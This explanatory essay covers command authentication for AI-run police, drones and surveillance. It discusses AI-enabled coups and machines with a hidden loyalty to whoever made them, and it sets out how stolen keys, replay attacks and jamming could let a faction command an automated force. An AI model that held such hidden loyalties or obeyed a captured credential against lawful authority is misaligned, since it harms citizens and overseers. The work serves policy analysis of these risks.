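# Authorization Keys and Command Authentication for AI-Run Police, Drones and Surveillance

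## How armed forces take orders, and what automation changes

Command authentication is the check a soldier, weapon or computer makes before acting on an order, to confirm that it comes from the holder of an accepted credential and that nobody has altered it on the way. A credential is whatever the receiver accepts as proof of who is giving the order, such as a password, a code card, a login or a cryptographic key. Armies have used passwords for about as long as they have posted sentries. For most of that time the password was only one check on an order, because the sentry also knew his officers by sight and judged their orders for himself.

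Automated force means police, military or surveillance systems that carry out orders with few or no people in between. Such a system acts on any order that arrives with the right credential, unless its designers have built in a further test. Who controls it therefore depends a good deal on which credentials it accepts and who holds them. The problem is most severe in a single-party autocracy, where no independent court or free election can settle who has the right to command. Most of the documented evidence, though, comes from democracies and from states with nuclear weapons.

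### Why rulers and plotters need the same people

When a head of state orders the army to clear a square, the order goes to a defence minister or chief of staff, then to a general, and down through colonels, captains and sergeants to the soldiers who will clear it. Each of them can do something other than obey. A general can ask for the order in writing, a colonel can claim that his trucks have no fuel, a captain can telephone a friend in the capital, and a conscript can fire over the heads of the crowd. Most soldiers obey most orders, so open refusal is rare. But a ruler who expects trouble from his officers will often not give the order at all, and this deterrent effect is probably larger than the effect of open refusal.

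Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP in August 2025 that American military personnel firmly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a president who wanted to overturn the constitution would get little active help from them. Dictators can rely less on principle and must buy more of their support, as the political scientist Heather Roff argued in 2016 on the blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that every authoritarian regime so far has used people to terrorise its population, and because people are fickle and open to bribes, the ruler must keep at least some of them content with money or status.

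The people who restrain a ruler can also remove him in a coup, a seizure of state power by insiders, usually soldiers or other members of the elite, through force or the threat of it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a typical military coup, a senior general sends battalions to occupy important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and announces on the radio that power has changed hands.

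Whether a coup succeeds depends on how soldiers outside the plot respond. In his conversation with Filan, Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers dread fighting one another and so want to join whichever side will win. An officer who hates the government will still defend it if he thinks everyone else will. Plotters therefore try to change what soldiers expect each other to do, which is why they seize the radio station. Singh also describes a meeting where plotters gather the top commanders in one room and tell them that all of them have already agreed, and nobody objects. On this account, a tenth of an army can beat the rest, even if the rest prefer the old ruler, because they cannot safely ask each other which side they would take.

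Plotters also need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where officers took power, met discontent throughout society, and eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

In a self-coup, also called an executive coup or *autogolpe*, the person who seizes power already holds office. A president packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes the checks on presidential power one by one until none is left. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when such a coup takes place, and carrying it out requires many collaborators.

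A struggle inside a single-party state fits neither description very well. There one party fills the offices of government, forbids rivals and demands the army's loyalty for itself, so contests for power take place within its leadership. A faction is a group within that leadership that acts together against the ruler (whoever holds supreme command when the struggle begins) or against a rival group. It might consist of three members of the party's top committee, the head of a security ministry and the general whose troops guard the capital. They can detain the ruler, have the committee vote him out and present the result as ordinary party business, without abolishing the party or the constitution. An officer who receives two contradictory orders that evening will find that both come from high officials on the proper letterhead, and he and several thousand others will have to decide whom to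 believe.

### What a digital signature proves

A machine in a human officer's place would need a rule for which orders to obey, and cryptography is the obvious source. A commenter on Roff's Duck of Minerva post asked what would regulate the commands given to automated security forces and suggested cryptographic methods.

A cryptographic key is a number, usually a very long one. In a digital signature scheme, the commander's computer generates two keys together. The commander keeps the secret key, and the public key goes into every machine that is supposed to obey. It does no harm if the enemy knows the public key. To sign an order, the computer combines the order with the secret key to produce a third number, the signature, which is sent with the order. The receiving machine combines the signature with the public key and checks the result against the order. If somebody has changed a word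 on the way, the check fails.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes, can illustrate the mechanism with numbers small enough to work through by hand. The commander picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is the pair (33, 3). The secret key is 7, because 7 times the 3 in the public key is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. In this example, the number 5 stands for "return to base".

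- To sign, the commander raises 5 to the 7th power, which is 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. The message is the order 5 with the signature 14.
- To check, the drone raises 14 to the 3rd power, which is 2,744, divides by 33 and gets remainder 5. That matches the order, so the drone accepts it.

If an intruder changes the order to 6 but leaves the signature as 14, the check fails, because 14 still yields 5. But anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, 7, and sign any order. Practical RSA keys therefore use products of more than 600 digits. The software also condenses a long order into a number of fixed length and signs that number.

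A command key is a secret key that signs or releases orders to an automated force. Verifying a signature establishes only that someone with the secret key signed this exact order. The result is the same whether that person was the ruler, his deputy or a thief, and whether or not the order is legal.

### The argument that automation removes the check

Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and workers for revenue. This dependence spreads power, whether or not anyone intended it to. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. A leader would then no longer have to persuade anyone in order to stage a coup or survive one.

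Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such an army to be built by default, since lawyers, legislators and officers would press for systems that follow the law. They give three reasons to worry anyway. First, a head of state is often the formal commander-in-chief and so can reasonably argue that the machines should follow his orders. Second, it is hard to specify what a machine should do when legal authorities disagree, and militaries may prefer machines that simply obey to machines that interpret the constitution. Third, governments may deploy systems before vetting them during or just before a war. They also consider hacking, a secret build-up of private forces, and machines with a hidden loyalty to whoever made them.

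Automated forces could enable a coup even if no government automates its whole army soon. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening, and the same would be true of a few battalions' worth of robots. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the force is enough if it obeys the plotter and the other nine tenths respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. This depends heavily on the nine tenths staying out. Human units might behave quite differently against robots than against other human units if they were willing to shoot at the robots and felt none of the horror of firing on fellow soldiers that Singh's theory depends on. No such case exists, so nobody knows how they would respond.

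The argument is also explicitly about AI much more capable than what existed when it was written, good enough to replace a human soldier completely. A weaker version applies to much less capable AI. The same commenter under Roff's post imagined riot-control robots that still require remote operators. There would be fewer operators than the riot police they replaced, and they would work unarmed in a handful of buildings, with a digital record of everything they did. A few armed loyalists could supervise them all. The operators could still refuse orders, but those who did would be more isolated and much easier to punish.

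In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that autocracies can currently be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove that limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, because tools that need so few operators might bypass the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own citizens. He still wants democracies to have these weapons, under close oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

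### How far automation has gone

As of late 2026, machines do much of the surveillance and a growing share of the navigation. People still make arrests and, in the systems that governments and companies have shown publicly, start attacks.

American police use drones as "first responders", which fly to an emergency call ahead of the patrol car. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, they launch from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds and have helped police find fleeing suspects, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Many more cities could start such programs, since over 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers they need to automate drone operations by February 2026, according to Lipton's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Regulators sped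 up the process in April 2025 and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. A waiver only permits an agency to start, however, and the drones mainly provide a view of the scene.

China's robot police are less alarming than they look. The model on trial at a Hangzhou intersection is 1.88 metres tall, spots e-bike riders without helmets and politely tells them off. It has no gun and no power of arrest, as The Star's *Guess who's policing the streets?* (2026) notes. Fifteen humanoids went on duty around the city's West Lake on 1 May, and human officers still handle enforcement there too. The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* describes this limit as part of the design. The Hangzhou model's maker, Supcon, has nearly 50 machines in about eight cities and expects close to 200 by the end of the year. They work from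 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between set positions without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, according to The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*. For command authentication, that platform matters more than the robots' mechanical arms, because anyone who can log in to it can dispatch the robots.

Automation is further along in surveillance. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), China has the world's largest AI-based public surveillance system, and its urban police increasingly work in command centres with data that AI has already sifted. Language models are now taking over parts of what used to be an officer's job, commanding and coordinating units based on that data. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which draws on a Financial Times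 investigation, reports that new cameras from Hikvision and Huawei automatically raise an alert when a crowd forms, and that officers can search footage by typing a description. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that the older system is still poor at guessing the intentions of people not already on a watch list.

For armed forces, a key measure of automation is how many drones one person can direct. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, with algorithms dividing up the reconnaissance, diversion and strike tasks (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026, *PLA Watch*). The state-owned electronics group CETC claims 96 drones per person, and its engineers say the swarm can finish its mission without a signal (Hosford 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*).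 These figures come from developers and state media, based on tests and publicity films, so they are better evidence of what China is aiming for than of what its units can do in a war. If the drones can work without a signal, they could carry on with a mission after their commander has lost the ability to call it off.

At a demonstration on a Maryland farm in August 2026, an operator for the company Auterion looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, picked five spots on it, flipped up a red cover and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank with chalk bombs, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA (2026) carried in Ukrainian.

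The Pentagon also wants to use fewer people to control whole fleets. In January its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) helped launch a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs a partner office, insisted that the human remain "the ethical decision maker". According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced progress on 19 November on the programme, which would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, but the software is still in development.

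### Counting who has to agree

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows what this does to the old check. Suppose a ruler or a plotter wants a battalion of 600 to surround the parliament. The battalion has five companies of 120, each with four platoons of 30, each with three squads of ten, counting leaders among their own soldiers. One battalion commander, five company commanders, 20 platoon leaders and 60 squad leaders pass the order on, which makes 86 people, and the other 514 only receive it. For the whole battalion to move, all 600 have to consent, if only by doing as they are told. The plan can survive some refusals, though it loses ten soldiers if a squad leader refuses and 120 if a company commander does.

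Keeping the plan secret is harder. Say that each person who knows its real purpose has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. If all 600 know, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or about 0.2 per cent. If only the 86 leaders know, it is 0.99<sup>86</sup>, about 42 per cent, which is a good reason to tell the troops that they are going on an exercise. (Real soldiers watch each other, so leaks and refusals would come in clusters. The direction of the effect is the same.)

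If 600 armed drones that all store the same public key replace the battalion, one person can sign one order, and all 600 will check the signature and carry out the order. Only one person must consent, and the chance that nobody talks is 99 per cent. The systems that developers have shown or claimed would fall between the battalion and this case if they were scaled up to 600 machines, counting only the people at the controls.

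| Force of 600 | People who must carry out the order | Lost if one of the lowest-ranking refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | 600 | 1 soldier |
| Drones in groups of five, as in the Maryland test (InternetUA) | 120 | 5 drones |
| Drones in swarms of 96 (Hosford) | 7 | up to 96 drones |
| Drones in swarms of 200 (Morris and colleagues) | 3 | 200 drones |
| Drones under one credential | 1 | 600 drones |

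The last row slightly understates how much the machines depend on people. Somebody has to charge 600 drones, arm them and keep the network running, and any of those people could sabotage the fleet. But they do this work routinely, before the order is given, and nobody has to tell them what the order is. Designers also don't have to rely on a single credential. They could give each group of drones a different key or require several signatures for one order, and Forethought recommends dividing control over military AI in similar ways.

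The arrangement in the last row would obviously appeal to a ruler. Guards strong enough to protect him have always been strong enough to depose him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, and 600 drones that obey only orders authorized with his key seem to solve it. They would appeal just as much to a faction that obtained the key. Does holding the command keys protect a ruler from a coup, and does it create a few credentials whose capture would give a faction control of the whole force?

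## What makes an order valid

When people call an order "valid", they may mean that the right person gave it, that the message is genuine, that the system accepts it, or that the act is legal. A ruler can prove to 600 drones that an order came from somebody who holds his key, but this doesn't settle whether the drones ought to obey it. On an ordinary day all four conditions are met and nobody needs to distinguish them. During a coup, when it matters most whom the machines obey, an order can meet some of them and fail others.

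### Four questions about one order

Suppose a city's police chief orders a drone to follow a stolen car. Four separate things can be true of her order:

- She has authority, which is the right, under law or party rules, to give a certain order. Authority usually comes with an office and ends when the person leaves it.
- The order passes authentication: it carries her credential and arrives unaltered.
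- Her credential has authorization, which is the system's rule about which credential may trigger which action. In practice this is often a table of permissions.
- The order has lawfulness, meaning that the ordered act is itself legal, whoever ordered it.

Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

| What happens | What fails |
|---|---|
| The chief lost her job this morning, but her login still works | Authority |
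| Interference garbles the order on its way to the drone | Authentication |
| A technician forgot to give her login permission to launch drones | Authorization |
| She tells the drone to film inside a critic's home without a warrant | Lawfulness |

In the last row, the chief has the right to order surveillance flights in general, even though this one is illegal. A lawyer might object that nobody has the authority to order an illegal act, which is true if authority means the right to order this particular flight. It helps to keep authority and legality separate because they are established by different evidence. A personnel file can show who the chief is, but it may take a judge to say whether the flight was legal.

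An order's authority depends on who gives it, what action it calls for and when it is given. Authentication depends on the credential and the message, authorization on the credential and the action, and lawfulness on the action and the circumstances. The drone receives the credential and the action but cannot tell who is using the credential, so it can check authentication and authorization by itself but has to assume that the order has authority and is lawful. A designer could send it a signed list of current office holders, but then whoever signs the list decides who has authority.

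### A genuine president with an unlawful order

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. Nobody doubted that it was him. He was commander-in-chief, and article 77 of the constitution allowed him to declare martial law in a war or a comparable national emergency. Within about an hour, the martial law command had banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, and soldiers and police were heading to the assembly building.

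Under the same article, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the assembly's members demand it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The troops moved slowly. One operations officer testified that he had held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for, and a colonel testified that he had told the troops behind him not to cross the bridge to the assembly. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had got into the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about three and a half hours later.

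On 4 April 2025 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. The judges found that there had been no emergency of the kind article 77 of the constitution requires for martial law. They also found that martial law ended quickly in part because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. It is hard to know how much of this half-heartedness was principled, because many of the soldiers had no idea why they were there, and a confused unit behaves much like one that is refusing orders.

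That night's orders were properly authenticated and authorized, but they were unlawful. Whether Yoon had authority is harder to settle. He held the only office that can declare martial law, but the office carried that power only under a condition that had not been met. Emergency powers often work like this, and with them authority and lawfulness partly overlap. The two still differ in how easily they can be checked, because anyone could confirm in a second that Yoon was president, while the court took four months to rule that there had been no emergency.

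If Yoon had sent drones that obeyed his key, nobody would have needed to tell them the purpose of the flight. Between 1 a.m. and 4.30 a.m. the president's declaration conflicted with the constitution, and every machine in the building would have had to follow one or the other. Few people would want a drone to decide whether the country faces an emergency, but it could easily check a message signed by the speaker of the assembly reporting the vote to end martial law. However, if drones stand down after such a vote, the obvious plan for a president who wants to keep martial law is to prevent it, which is what Yoon tried to do if the special forces commander told the truth.

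### When a credential outlasts the right to use it

Suppose plotters hold a gun to a ruler's head and make him sign an order that withdraws the drones from his palace. The signature is genuine, his key is authorized to trigger a withdrawal, and withdrawing drones is legal, but he did not consent freely. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) takes the standard view that people are not morally responsible for decisions they were coerced into. Most legal systems also let people escape a contract they signed under threat. By the same reasoning, the withdrawal order has no authority.

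A rule that coerced orders are invalid would be easy to abuse, because a ruler whose order had gone badly wrong could claim afterwards that somebody had forced him to give it. The rule would also come too late to stop drones that had already been sent out. A general who knows the ruler might hear that something is wrong with his voice, but a drone that checks only the signature can't detect coercion, so the ruler needs a deliberate way to signal it, such as a second code that looks normal but raises an alarm.

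The same problem arises without a threat of force when a government dismisses a commander. If it dismisses a general at noon, his authority ends then, but the machines will accept his credential until they receive notice of the revocation. He could therefore still command an army as a private citizen until that evening, or even later in the case of a drone out of radio contact.

Orders given in advance make this harder. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would work through an operation with experts and simulations, then authorize the machines' actions before it began. This makes sense for machines that act faster than people can follow. But suppose a general signs such a directive on Monday and loses his post on Wednesday, and on Friday the drones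 meet the conditions for an attack. Armies mostly treat an order as standing until somebody cancels it, so that air defences, for example, keep working when their commander is dismissed. That rule looks much worse if the government dismissed the general for plotting a coup. Someone has to decide whether the software checks his authority as of Monday or as of Friday.

In other cases, the rightful holder of a valid credential uses it for a corrupt purpose. In an FBI sting, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His job entitled him to search the database, but department policy forbade private searches. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer-crime law, because the law concerned whether he could open the files, not why he did.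 The majority worried that otherwise an employee who read the news on a work computer might be a criminal. Van Buren had authorization to use the database but no authority to make this search, and the database could not detect the problem because his query did not include his purpose.

The same gap matters a good deal in a single-party state. In a surveillance system, a security chief who tracks senior leaders' movements to arrest them looks just like one who tracks them to protect them.

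### Two presidents and one constitution

In the cases so far, there was a right answer about who held office, even if the machine could not determine it. In Russia in 1993, the answer was in dispute. On 21 September President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. The constitution then in force did not allow this, and provided that a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body would lose them immediately. The Constitutional Court ruled against Yeltsin that night. Parliament swore in his vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, as acting president, and Rutskoi named his own defence minister. Yeltsin answered that he had a mandate from the voters, who had backed him in an April referendum, and that the old constitution had brought the country to a standstill.

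For nearly two weeks the army had two commanders-in-chief and mostly tried to stay out of the dispute. On 4 October it sided with Yeltsin, and its tanks shelled the parliament building. By Yeltsin's account, his defence minister had asked for the order in writing. A new constitution followed in December.

The clause under which the president immediately loses power reads almost like a line of code, but it had little effect because the officers who would have had to act on it waited to see who would win. An automated force that followed the clause would have started obeying Rutskoi within hours. One that accepted only the president's key would have kept obeying Yeltsin, whatever the court ruled. Lawyers could defend either design, and whoever wrote the software would have had more influence on the outcome than the judges did.

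### Who may order force in the United States

On paper, the American military chain of command is short. The president is commander-in-chief, and by statute orders normally go from him to the secretary of defense and then to the commander responsible for a region or a type of operation. The president and the secretary are both civilians. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, advises them and may pass on their orders, but commands no combat forces.

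Authority is more divided inside the country. Police answer to cities, counties and states, and federal agents answer to their own departments. The National Guard answers to a governor until the president calls it into federal service. An 1878 law bars the army from ordinary policing unless the Constitution or Congress permits it. When President Trump called up Guard troops for Chicago in October 2025, Illinois sued, but the Supreme Court did not issue its interim ruling against him until late December. During those weeks, the president and the governor would have disagreed about where a machine in the Illinois Guard could be sent.

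Soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders. A court-martial generally presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier in doubt is supposed to obey, and one who refuses does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that this means people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though nobody has to steer it by hand. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before development and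 again before it enters service, unless an exception applies, such as the one for certain defences against incoming attacks.

Officials give these approvals to a type of weapon, long before anyone orders an attack. For authentication, designers must guard against tampering and interference by "unauthorized parties". It is the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon who must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive's policy section has no rule for a weapon that receives an unlawful order from a properly authorized commander. The weapon must attack in line with what its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask for more input. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover a military drone that only films a demonstration, or anything the police own.

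On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive so that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The updated directive is to be reviewed every year. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass "to accomplish a lawful objective".

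There are two ways to read this. On the first, an order with an unlawful objective falls outside the chain of command, so a machine that ignored it would still be respecting the chain. On the second, "lawful" only describes the purpose of a chain of command, and the machine should obey its commander, who answers for the order later. The second seems closer to what the White House intended, because the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law and gives the machines no such duty, but the wording allows either. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a commander is "properly designated", which was the problem in Moscow.

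The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. The 2023 text was still in force on 12 June, when Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary about the risks of a hasty revision (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the department has either missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it.

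A revision may well not settle whom the machines obey. Gallego's six questions to the secretary were about friendly fire, foreign manipulation, harm to civilians and the briefing of allies, not what a weapon should do if its own commander misuses it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put the phrase about human judgment into law, along with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would be harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, which the next president can rescind. But a requirement for human judgment would not by itself stop a president from seizing power with an army of drones, because the president would be exercising that judgment.

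The Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start work by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command takes an act of Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned forces, so it may never direct many of them in battle. If it does, lawyers could argue for years about whether delegated powers are enough, but the drones would accept the new commander's credential from the day it was issued.

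### Who may order force in China

China's armed forces owe obedience to the Communist Party. The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, but the two have the same members and work as one body. The commission operates under the "chairman responsibility system", which has been in the state constitution since 1982 and which the party added to its own charter in 2017. According to official accounts, the chairman leads and commands all the armed forces and decides every important question of defence.

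In China, the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission matters more than the title of head of state. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping was neither China's president nor the party's general secretary, but he chaired the commission, and the army entered Beijing on its orders. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops in, and a court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison. The leadership still treats obedience to the chairman's personal command as a test of loyalty. In January 2026 the army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, another member, of trampling on the chairman responsibility system.

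Since January 2018 the commission has also had sole command of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that puts down riots and guards important sites. It previously shared control with the State Council, China's cabinet. Local officials, who could once call out units much more freely, now have to request them. The ordinary police, who run the traffic robots and much of the camera network, remain under the Ministry of Public Security and local governments, with party committees over them. A city's cameras and the armed units that might act on what they show therefore belong to different chains of command, which meet only near the top.

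Civilian bodies have a formal role. The legislature's standing committee or the State Council decides on martial law, depending on how much of the country it covers. But under a 1996 law, if the police and armed police are not enough, the State Council can only propose that the commission send the army. The party's charter requires the party to act within the constitution and the law, but no court can overrule the commission, so in practice an order from the chairman is lawful unless the party later decides otherwise.

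The chairman's own position also has a legal basis, which other people control. The party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, decides who sits on the party commission, and the National People's Congress can remove the chairman of the state commission. If a few senior leaders detained the chairman and voted him out in a closed meeting, they would have followed neither procedure, though they might then convene the Central Committee to approve what they had done. An officer could believe in good faith either that the chairman still commanded him or that he no longer did.

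### What ranks first when the law and the ruler conflict

Human institutions can leave open the question of what makes an order valid. American enlisted soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and to obey the president's orders, and the oath has no clause for when they can't do both. This vagueness is partly useful, because a president who doesn't know whether the army would follow him has a reason not to test it, and so do his opponents. When the two duties do conflict, thousands of people decide for themselves whether to obey, while watching what everyone else does.

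The rule for conflicting orders has to be in the software before they arrive. If a drone receives a signed order from the president and a signed countermand from the assembly, its program determines what it does, even if the programmer never considered the case. If the table of permissions lists the president's key and not the assembly's, the drone will obey the president even when the law gives the assembly the final say, although nobody decided that it should. The simplest rules would have produced very different results in Seoul and Moscow.

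| Rule in the software | Seoul, just after the vote | Moscow, just after the court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The president's key ranks first | Drones keep enforcing martial law | Drones obey Yeltsin |
| A key held by the assembly or the court ranks first | Drones stand down | Drones stop obeying Yeltsin |
| Drones freeze if the keys conflict | Drones stay where they are | Drones obey neither side |

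Freezing the force when keyholders disagree favours whoever is ahead at that moment. In Seoul, frozen drones would have kept lawmakers out of the assembly if they were already in its doorways, but let them in if they were still outside. Freezing also lets anyone with one of the keys switch off the force, including an invading army that obtains one. Giving priority to orders from the assembly or the court avoids this, but then a faction that captures the speaker's key can overrule an elected president.

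A more capable system could read the constitution and judge for itself, and it might do this well. Someone would still have to decide whose interpretation it must accept as final, and whether it may refuse an order at all. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* discusses the same problem in NSPM-11. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum requires lawful use but doesn't settle whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress defines it. He wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier, but warns that it works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances. A ranking written into software would constrain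 those people a little more, though one of them could have it rewritten.

Another drawback of a written ranking is that plotters can read it. They no longer have to guess what several thousand officers will do, and can instead plan to get the right key or stop the right vote. But an open rule might also prevent some fights, because the side the machines won't obey knows in advance that it would lose.

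Ranking authorities looks easier in China, where the chairman of the Central Military Commission formally comes first and no court can overrule him. But the Central Committee's power over the commission depends on armed personnel accepting its decisions. If drones accept only orders signed with the chairman's key, they will keep following his orders even after the committee votes to dismiss him, unless he has already given someone else the means to cancel the key.

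## How a machine checks who sent an order

To accept or cancel a key, a machine has to receive and check a message. Suppose a ruler wants 40 drones to film the crowd at a bridge in his capital this afternoon. He can't sign the orders for every patrol in the country himself, so he has given a general some of his powers over the capital, and she has passed a few of them to the major on duty, who writes the order.

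### One order, from the ruler to the drone

| Field | In this order | What the drone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The duty major | The major's key traces back to the ruler's |
| Unit | Drones 1 to 40 | Its own number is on the list |
| Action | Patrol and film | The major may order this |
| Area | Within 2 km of the bridge | The major may send drones there |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Its clock shows an earlier time |
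| Sequence number | 4,817 | The last number it accepted from the major was lower |

Each field prevents someone from misusing a genuine order. If the order didn't name a unit, anyone who recorded it could send it to 40 other drones. If it didn't name an area, someone could use it to send the drones over a newspaper office.

The major's computer signs all six fields together. The drone then runs the check that cryptographers write as Verify(public key, message, signature), which returns true or false.

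The drone has no copy of the major's public key, because majors change posts too often. It stores only the public half of the ruler's root key, the key at the top of the system, which decides which other keys the machines accept. The order therefore travels with two delegated credentials, each of which is a signed message in its own right. In the first, the ruler certifies the general's public key and lets her order patrols, filming and roadblocks anywhere in the capital until 31 December. In the second, the general certifies the major's public key and lets the major order patrols and filming in the river district until 6 p.m. The drone runs three checks:

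1. Verify(ruler's public key, general's credential, ruler's signature)
2. Verify(general's public key, major's credential, general's signature)
3. Verify(major's public key, order, major's signature)

The drone gets the general's public key from the first credential and the major's from the second, so it can't skip a step. If all three signatures are valid, it compares the order with the limits in both credentials and obeys only if the order is within both. This stops the general from handing out powers she doesn't have. If she signed a credential that let the major fire on crowds, all three signatures would pass, but the drone still wouldn't fire because her own credential doesn't allow it. Web browsers use a similar chain to check that a bank's website is genuine.

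### Old orders and cancelled credentials

Suppose the ruler ordered the drones around his palace back to base for repairs last month. A plotter who recorded that message can't alter it, but he can send it again on the night of the coup, and every signature will pass. This is called a replay attack. If the order has expired, the drone rejects it based on the expiry field. Before then, the sequence number stops the attack, because the drone rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted.

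Under the numbering rule, the drone will discard order 4,816 if 4,817 arrives first, even if 4,816 was an instruction to keep away from a hospital. The drone also needs memory that survives a flat battery and a clock that nobody can set back.

If a general changes sides, the ruler revokes her credential by signing an order for every machine to stop accepting it. Because the drones check the whole chain of credentials, this also cuts off the major and everyone else who got their powers from her, including those still loyal to the ruler.

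Revocation only works on machines that receive it. If a drone is behind a hill, or allies of a general whose credential was revoked are jamming its radio, it can't tell whether a credential is still valid or the revocation just hasn't arrived. An expiry date works without radio contact because it is already inside the credential. That is a good reason to issue short-lived credentials and renew them constantly. A ruler can then cut somebody off by not renewing their credential.

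### Twelve hours out of contact

Suppose the major's credential lasts 12 hours and the general issues it at 6 a.m. If a plotter steals the major's key five minutes later and blocks any revocation, the drones will obey the plotter until 6 p.m. If nobody steals the key, but the major's unit loses contact with the capital at 6.05 a.m., the drones will stop obeying the loyal major at 6 p.m. The software has to treat both cases alike because in each the drone has a valid credential and has received no revocation.

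Choosing a different number of hours does not solve the problem. Assume the unit renews its credential continuously while in contact, and that breaks in contact last six hours on average, with longer ones steadily rarer (an exponential distribution). The chance that a break outlasts a credential of L hours is e<sup>−L/6</sup>.

| Credential lasts | Longest a stolen one works | Share of breaks that stop a loyal unit |
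|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 85% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 51% |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 14% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 2% |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from 24 hours to 12 halves the time a thief can use it, but it also stops a loyal unit about seven times as often. The six-hour average outage is an invented figure, and it fits storms and broken masts better than deliberate jamming. An enemy can keep jamming the radio until every credential has expired, so an army that expects a foreign war will want long-lived credentials, while city police can manage with short-lived ones.

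Even a credential that expires after 12 hours lasts a long time in a coup. Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours, so a 12-hour credential stolen at the start would still have worked after it ended.

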